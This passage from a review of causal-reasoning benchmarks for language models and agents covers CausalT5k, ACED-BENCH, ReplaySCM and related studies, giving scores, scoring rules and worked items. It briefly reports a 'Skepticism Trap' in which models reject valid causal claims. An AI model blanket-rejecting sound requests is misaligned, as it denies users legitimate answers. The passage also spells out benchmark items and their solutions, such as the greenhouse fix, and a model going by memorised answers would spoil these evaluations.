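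Without code, a model has to work out an average from more than 500 rows of text, so it is likely to rely on the variable names instead. The researchers gave three models data on a drink that was either healthy or harmful, and tested each version under the names "HealthPlus" and "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time. Each model was right in two of the four cases without having used the data. If the test had included only the cases where the name matched the effect, GPT-4o and Gemini would have gotten everything right.

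Hints made a large difference. The easiest questions name the confounder and tell the model to adjust for it, while the hardest ask only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Even with code, o4-mini fell from 57% on the easiest to 33% on the hardest. Part of the drop may come from the marking. For Simpson's paradox, a model gets full marks only if it points out that the overall figures are misleading. The easiest question asks for this but the hardest doesn't, so a model that adjusted correctly and answered briefly could lose marks. GPT-4o's marks also differed from human graders' marks by an average of 11% of the maximum. Such differences may cancel out over many answers, but they are large compared with o4-mini's two-point gain from code.

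### Rejecting too much and accepting too much

A model can avoid accepting any invalid causal claim by rejecting all causal claims. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a benchmark of 5,147 short cases. Some describe sound designs, such as a randomised trial or a lottery for places, and others contain a trap, such as reverse causation or a sample made up only of survivors. The benchmark reports the share of valid claims that a model accepts ("Utility") separately from the share of invalid claims that it rejects ("Safety").

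If half of the claims are valid, a model that rejects everything has an accuracy of 50%, the same as one that accepts everything or guesses at random. Reporting Utility and Safety separately distinguishes these models. The model that rejects everything scores 0% on Utility and 100% on Safety, and the model that accepts everything scores the reverse. Geng and colleagues report a "Skepticism Trap", in which models reject valid claims. Some of those rejections could be reasonable, since a trial described in a few hundred words may leave out details a careful reader would want, such as how many patients dropped out.

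When the evidence is insufficient, the benchmark requires the model to name the problem, ask for the missing fact that would resolve it, and decline to endorse the claim until it has that fact. The model gets no credit for saying that "more research is needed". Suppose the hospital's file has a column for high blood pressure with no date. A good answer would ask whether doctors measured it before or after the dose, because the timing determines whether to adjust for it.

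### Why some questions should have no answer

Questions that the data can't answer are rare in benchmarks drawn from published research. When Leban and colleagues compiled questions from existing sources to guide the design of their exam, 99.6% had an identifiable answer, since researchers tend to publish studies that reach one. A model that never checked whether a question could be answered would lose at most 0.4% of the marks on such a set as a result. But a manager with a data file doesn't know in advance whether it can answer the question, and if it can't, a confident estimate may be worse than none.

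A test should mix unanswerable questions with answerable ones that look similar, so that a model can't do well by always answering or always declining. It should also distinguish unanswerable questions from those whose answers are merely imprecise. With 200 patients, the hospital can't tell whether the treatment helps, but the effect is identifiable, so the right response is an estimate with a wide interval, which more records would narrow. If nobody had recorded severity, more records of the same kind wouldn't help, although an agent able to run a randomised trial could still find out whether the treatment works.

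"Cannot be determined" can also omit useful information. The hospital's figures can't show whether treatment would have cured a severely ill patient who went untreated and stayed ill, but they limit the chance to between one in six and five in six. CausalDS would mark a single number wrong here and an abstention right. A better scoring rule would give the most credit for reporting the range.

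## Agents that choose their own experiments

In CausalDS and most of the tests before it, the model works with evidence that someone else collected. An agent that runs its own experiments also has to decide what to find out. In the hospital example, it would have to think of randomising the treatment before using all the available patients in less informative experiments.

*ACED-BENCH* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with two suites. In ACED-Repair, the agent has to find out why a simulated system is failing and recommend a fix. In ACED-Query, it has to collect the data to answer a specific question about a system. Some models rank very differently on the two suites. GPT-6 Astra leads ACED-Repair but does poorly on ACED-Query, while Gemini 3.1 Pro does the reverse.

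### A failing greenhouse

One ACED-Repair world is a greenhouse with a low yield. Irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day, far below the best setting of 25.6. The low setting locks up micronutrients, a change the agent can't observe, and after two more hidden stages it damages the leaves. Dead leaf tissue is a measurable sign of the problem. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause, and three other controls lower the yield if the agent sets them too high. Canopy temperature and soil moisture don't affect yield but correlate with it because of a hidden difference between planting groups.

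The agent can run 15 experiments. In each one, it sets the controls to levels it chooses and sees the results. A hidden structural causal model (SCM) generates those results, so the benchmark can calculate what any fix would do, including fixes the agent never tried.

Other worlds are set in battery factories, data centres, clinics and six further domains. Each domain has a pool of realistic names, and the program randomly assigns each name a causal role. Irrigation might be the root cause in one greenhouse and irrelevant in the next, so a model can't identify the cause by recalling what usually harms crops. This also makes the test unlike real troubleshooting, where an experienced grower would start with the most likely causes. Here that experience would be useless or misleading. Chen and colleagues suggest that future worlds should let domain knowledge narrow the search without giving away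 the answer.

The worlds have nine causal structures. Many have a single cause, and three of the harder kinds are these:

- In *synergy* worlds, the fix needs two controls together, much like the AND rule in the blicket experiments.
- In *competing-cause* worlds, two separate causes do damage at once, and removing one leaves the other in place.
- In *hidden-subtype* worlds, some units belong to a subgroup that needs its own treatment, so a single setting for everyone fails.

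Some worlds also have confounding or selection that makes the passive data misleading, as the raw recovery rates were in the hospital.

### Scoring a repair

The main score is the share of the best fix's benefit that the agent's recommendation recovers:

benefit = (yield with the agent's fix − current yield) / (yield with the best fix − current yield).

In the greenhouse, the best irrigation setting raises a typical unit's yield from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre per week, a gain of 350. A fix passes if it achieves at least 0.9 of this gain, which means a yield of at least 1,005. An agent that treats the leaf damage directly and reaches 850 would score 160/350 = 0.46. One that finds the right control but sets it too low and reaches 980 would score 290/350 = 0.83, so both would fail. A third agent that chooses a setting nearer the optimum and reaches 1,010 would pass with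 0.91.

To have its answer *accepted*, the agent must also explain the mechanism by naming a valid marker of the hidden cause (dead leaf tissue), listing the decoys (canopy temperature and soil moisture), and saying whether each true lever raises or lowers the yield. The score for the decoy list is the number of items it shares with the correct list, divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. Naming only canopy temperature would score one half.

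Requiring an explanation makes it harder for an agent to pass by luck, but it also takes up experiments the agent could use for the repair. Once the agent has found the right irrigation setting, confirming that soil moisture is a decoy won't raise the yield. The fix rate and the acceptance rate are therefore both worth reporting.

### Results

GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in 53% of worlds and had 43% of its answers accepted, averaged over three runs. The corresponding figures were 44% and 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 38% and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model had under 4% accepted. The evaluation set is small. The percentages are consistent with 54 worlds, so each world would account for about two percentage points.

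Models solved many single-cause worlds, and the two GPT-6 models also solved many synergy worlds. No model fixed more than 6% of the worlds with competing causes or hidden subtypes. In the competing-cause worlds, agents rarely recommended a fix for both causes. In three hidden-subtype worlds, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out which treatment each subgroup needed but left out the fix for a second cause.

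The near-zero pass rates are partly due to the pass mark. If two causes each account for half of the lost yield, an agent that removes one recovers 0.5 of the benefit and fails, just like an agent that found nothing. It's also unclear how many of these worlds anyone could solve with 15 experiments. A search with full access to the simulator found a passing fix for every test world, but it wasn't limited to 15 experiments. Testing a skilled human or a purpose-built program under that limit would show how much of the failure is due to the agents.

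### Where investigations stop

Chen and colleagues re-simulated every experiment as if it had been the agent's final recommendation, to see how far each investigation got. The table shows the share of episodes that reached each step in each model's first run. A "true lever" is a control that is part of the fix, and a test of it counts only if the agent changed nothing else at the same time.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
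|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a true lever | 94% | 91% | 59% | 67% | 67% | 57% |
| In the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% | 63% | 59% | 54% |
| Ran a working fix | 50% | 44% | 39% | 33% | 15% | 6% |
| Recommended one | 50% | 50% | 39% | 33% | 15% | 2% |
| Also explained it | 41% | 43% | 17% | 11% | 4% | 2% |

The GPT-6 models nearly always found a control and moved it in the right direction. Their failures usually came from lacking a second control or the right dose. Claude Opus 5.5 failed at the first step, finding a control and moving it in the right direction, in about 40% of its episodes. When it succeeded, it usually went on to find a working fix, and many of its remaining failures came at the explanation.

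Gemini 3.1 Pro tested levers in the helpful direction more often than Claude Opus 5.5 did, but it ran a working fix in only 6% of episodes, compared with 39% for Claude. Its low score seems to come from the later search for the right dose or combination, not from failing to find causes.

Agents that had run a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. In a few episodes, GPT-6.1 Sol never ran a working fix but still recommended one, extrapolating correctly from its other results.

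### Notes, budgets and luck

At each turn of ACED-Repair, the agent sees only its latest result and its own notes. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the whole conversation visible, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rose from 41% to 56%, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 4% to 19%. Claude Opus 5.5's fix rate rose from 39% to 52%, although its acceptance hardly changed. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no clear change.

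However, results vary a lot between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance was 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs with identical settings. The significance test that gives p = 0.02 for GPT-6 Astra's improvement gives p = 0.003 for the difference between the first two of those runs, so the p-values are weak evidence. The ranges of the ordinary runs give better evidence. GPT-6 Astra's 56% is above all three of its ordinary runs (39% to 48%), and Claude Opus 5.5's fix rate of 52% is also above all three of its ordinary runs (35% to 39%).

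Doubling the number of experiments to 30 raised Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance from 17% to 30%, and cutting it to eight lowered its fix rate from 39% to 26%. Differences between models in ACED-Repair therefore partly reflect how well they keep records and how much they learn from each experiment. Both skills matter in real research, but a model could be weak at either and still understand confounding well.

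### A script that fixes as much

A simple program found fixes nearly as often as the best agent, GPT-6 Astra. The program takes one batch of passive measurements and ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the outcome. It then tests the top three in both directions and searches for the best dose of the most promising one or two. With the same budget, it fixed about 51% of the evaluation worlds, and GPT-6 Astra fixed 53%. A program that first inferred a causal graph and then ran similar tests fixed 46%, and one that chose controls and doses at random fixed 13%.

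The ranking program has some advantages over the agents, since it keeps every measurement in memory and requests controls by catalogue number instead of describing them in words. GPT-6 Astra fixed 65% of worlds when the full conversation was visible, well above the program's rate.

The program uses correlations to draw up a shortlist and experiments to test it. That is a good way to find a cause, so the program's success doesn't mean that ACED-Repair has a shortcut of the kind found in CLadder. But the program is poor at stating the mechanism, and it fixed none of the competing-cause or hidden-subtype worlds. Since a fixed routine can reach a fix rate of about 50%, any evidence that agents do something more has to come from the explanations and the harder structures.

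Scripts have also beaten agents at recovering whole causal graphs on a budget. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) paired the PC algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions. This script reached an F1 of 43, against 32 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 23 for GPT-5.4. Randomly drawn graphs scored 24, so GPT-5.4's experiments gave it no advantage over guessing on this measure. Deb and colleagues present these results mainly as a check of the benchmark, whose random baseline they consider too high.

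### When the question says what to look for

ACED-Query gives the agent a narrower task. In one question, the agent must find a change to a screening programme that would detect disorders earlier without increasing the burden of false positives. It can request ordinary data or data from interventions, and it has four turns but must use the last one to answer. The solution is to compare how each possible change affects both outcomes. An expanded test panel raises early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and leaves false positives almost unchanged.

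The main set has 70 tasks. Sixty are decisions like this one, and ten ask for a list of all the causes or effects of a variable. A separate set of yes/no questions names the exact comparison. Each model worked in three set-ups: one that only requests data and reads summaries, one that can also write code, and a "modular" one that splits planning, analysis and interpretation into separate steps. Each model also answered every question without any data. These are the scores on the main set for seven of the 17 models:

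| | Guess without data | Data summaries | With code | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 83% | 86% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 40% | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 83% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 41% | 77% | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42% | 63% | 77% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45% | 64% | 77% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45% | 53% | 19% | 51% |

The guesses are surprisingly good for questions that mostly have more than two possible answers. Seven of the ten lists are empty, so cautiously answering "none" is usually right. Some decisions may also be guessable from the story, since anyone might expect an expanded test panel to detect more disorders. Chen and colleagues tested whether names reveal the answers by replacing them with neutral labels, and Claude Opus 5.5's guessing score fell only from 45.3% to 44.4%. But they ran that test on questions about causal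 structure, not on the decisions, which make up most of the main set. ACED-Repair is less vulnerable to this kind of guessing because it assigns roles at random.

The guesses also affect how to interpret the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90%, 32 points above its guess, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 91%, 51 points above its guess. GPT-6 Astra scored 41% in the modular set-up, slightly below its guess, so three rounds of data collection did not improve its result.

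### Why the ranking changes

GPT-6 Astra's 41% probably doesn't reflect a lack of causal skill, because the same model scored 77% on the same tasks when it could write code, within one task of Gemini 3.1 Pro in that set-up. On decisions where the task was to find any change with a large enough benefit, it got all 12 right with code but three in the modular set-up. Its score on the yes/no questions was also higher with code, at 94% compared with 62%. Most of the reversal between these two models depends on the set-up.

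Turn limits probably play a part. When the limit was 5,000 rows of data instead of four turns, eight of nine models did better on the decision tasks with the code set-up, and the average gain across all nine was 7.3 points. Only four did better with the modular set-up. A program designed for the task scored 96% within four turns, so four turns are enough for an agent that plans well.

The parser is another possible cause. Agents write their data requests in ordinary language, and Claude Opus 4.6 translates them into formal queries. The parser accepted 93.8% of the requests from Claude agents but only 79.4% of those from other agents, and a rejected request still uses up a turn. If requests succeeded or failed independently, a Claude agent would get all three of its requests through 83% of the time, and another agent 50% of the time. This could give Claude models an advantage, though it can't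 explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's high rank. The 79.4% covers many models, so the GPT-6 models' own rate could be higher or lower.

ACED-Query has some faulty items too. The data software treats any category named "None" as missing, so the summaries omit it. This affects 66 of the 70 worlds. One task has no answer that the scoring rules accept. Since the best agents still score above 90%, these faults can't have ruined many tasks, but they may affect some set-ups more than others.

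Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 79% in every ACED-Query set-up but almost never repaired anything in ACED-Repair, and this gap is harder to attribute to format. The most likely reason is that ACED-Repair requires more search. ACED-Query has categorical variables with a few values each, and the question states the goal and the constraints. In ACED-Repair, the agent has to form its own hypotheses, choose doses on a continuous scale, and remember what it has already ruled out. Running ACED-Repair worlds with the faulty control named in the question, or ACED-Query with 15 turns, would show which difference matters most.

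### Choosing evidence and using it

GPT-6 Astra's lead in ACED-Repair has some support from another test. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng et al., 2026) gave agents a set of variables named with random strings and asked which of them directly affect an outcome. A good experiment changes one variable while holding the others fixed. GPT-6 Astra ran such experiments without being told to and found exactly the right set of causes every time. Three other models ran them only when given a written five-step procedure, and then found the right set in 87%, 73% and 40% of attempts.

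Liu and colleagues also separated choosing experiments from interpreting them. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of properly controlled experiments, it identified the direct causes in 14 of 15 systems. When the supplied experiments let the other variables respond, which makes an indirect cause look like a direct one, it did so in nine. Across 3,802 episodes with linear effects, they found that experimental design accounted for 94.4% of the errors whose source they could identify.

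Many errors classed as "design" errors are failures to analyse data the agent already has. In 80% of the linear episodes with stored observational data, the agent had enough data to identify the direct causes but never ran the analysis. Giving it a few basic statistical tools improved its accuracy more than multiplying its budget by 125.

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), agents experimented on networks of 20 invented genes, then had to diagnose a hidden fault and propose a treatment. Interpreting the experiments was the harder part. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 systems of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them, a wider gap between fixing and explaining than in ACED-Repair. A treatment can work by acting downstream of the fault, as the leaf treatments do in the greenhouse, without revealing where the fault is.

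The agents did not choose their experiments well. Only 24.1% of their experiments could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation, compared with 19.2% of experiments picked at random. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes a similar weakness as a confirmation bias that affects which evidence models select, not how they interpret it. Even so, the agent saw at least one result that could distinguish the true fault from a rival in 91% of the relevant sessions, but it diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of those sessions.

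Gogleva and colleagues then gave seven models the complete record of an investigation. The models picked the right explanation 88% to 100% of the time when the record included what each rival explanation predicted for each experiment, and 51% to 74% of the time when it didn't. They could compare predictions with results, but they struggled to work out the predictions on their own.

The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. In a controlled experiment on one variable, the agent can read the answer almost directly from the result, because the outcome either changes or doesn't. In the gene networks, the agent has to trace each possible fault through many connections before it can interpret a result. How much of the difficulty lies in choosing experiments depends on how hard the results are to interpret.

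Agents also tend to stop early. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents studied one simulated crystal and predicted a property of another. Both successful and failed runs left about half of the experiments unused, and failed runs often ended with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own data. Telling the agent to check for such contradictions raised accuracy from 48% to 60% on small systems. Correct predictions were again weak evidence of a correct explanation. On systems with six variables, GPT-5.2 got 92% of predictions right from passive data alone, but its F1 for the causal graph was only 0.47. When it could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80% and its F1 rose to 0.80.

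### When the experiments come with the question

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) gives the model a fixed set of experimental results instead of letting it choose experiments. Each problem has six to ten binary variables and tables showing what happened under various interventions. The model must return the whole mechanism as a small program, with one logical rule for each variable that depends on others. The benchmark runs this program on the interventions in the tables and on eight new ones.

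Suppose Y is 1 when R is 0, and becomes 0 when someone sets R to 1. The rule "Y = not R" reproduces both results, and "Y = R" reproduces neither. Any rule that gives the correct results gets full credit, however the model writes it.

When the order of the variables was hidden, GPT-5.4 wrote a program that reproduced all of the tables in 63% of problems. In 29% of all problems, the program also got every new intervention right. The model's F1 for which variables affect which was 0.89, which on its own would have made the task look nearly solved, but it got the whole graph right in only 28% of problems.

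Missing evidence accounts for part of the failure. A search program reproduced the tables in almost every problem but got all the new interventions right in only 62% of them, so the tables often fit more than one mechanism. The program could try thousands of rules, while the language models had to answer without running code. Batzoglou then added results until they ruled out every known alternative mechanism. After that, every model answer that reproduced the tables also got all the new interventions right.

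An agent that chose its own experiments could have filled such gaps. In one problem, GPT-5.4's rule for a variable matched every row in the tables but failed when four other variables were all 0, a combination the tables didn't include. In a setting like ACED's, the model could have set those four variables to 0 and observed the result.

One ReplaySCM task asks for an experiment. The model gets a mechanism that fits the tables and has to write a different one that also fits, then name an intervention that would tell the two apart. With the variable order hidden, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 95% of these problems, although it had found a fitting mechanism by itself in only 11% of the problems they came from. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 84%, having found a fitting mechanism by itself in 62%. The models could design an experiment to separate two explanations when they were given one of them, but in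 ACED-Repair they have to come up with both explanations themselves.
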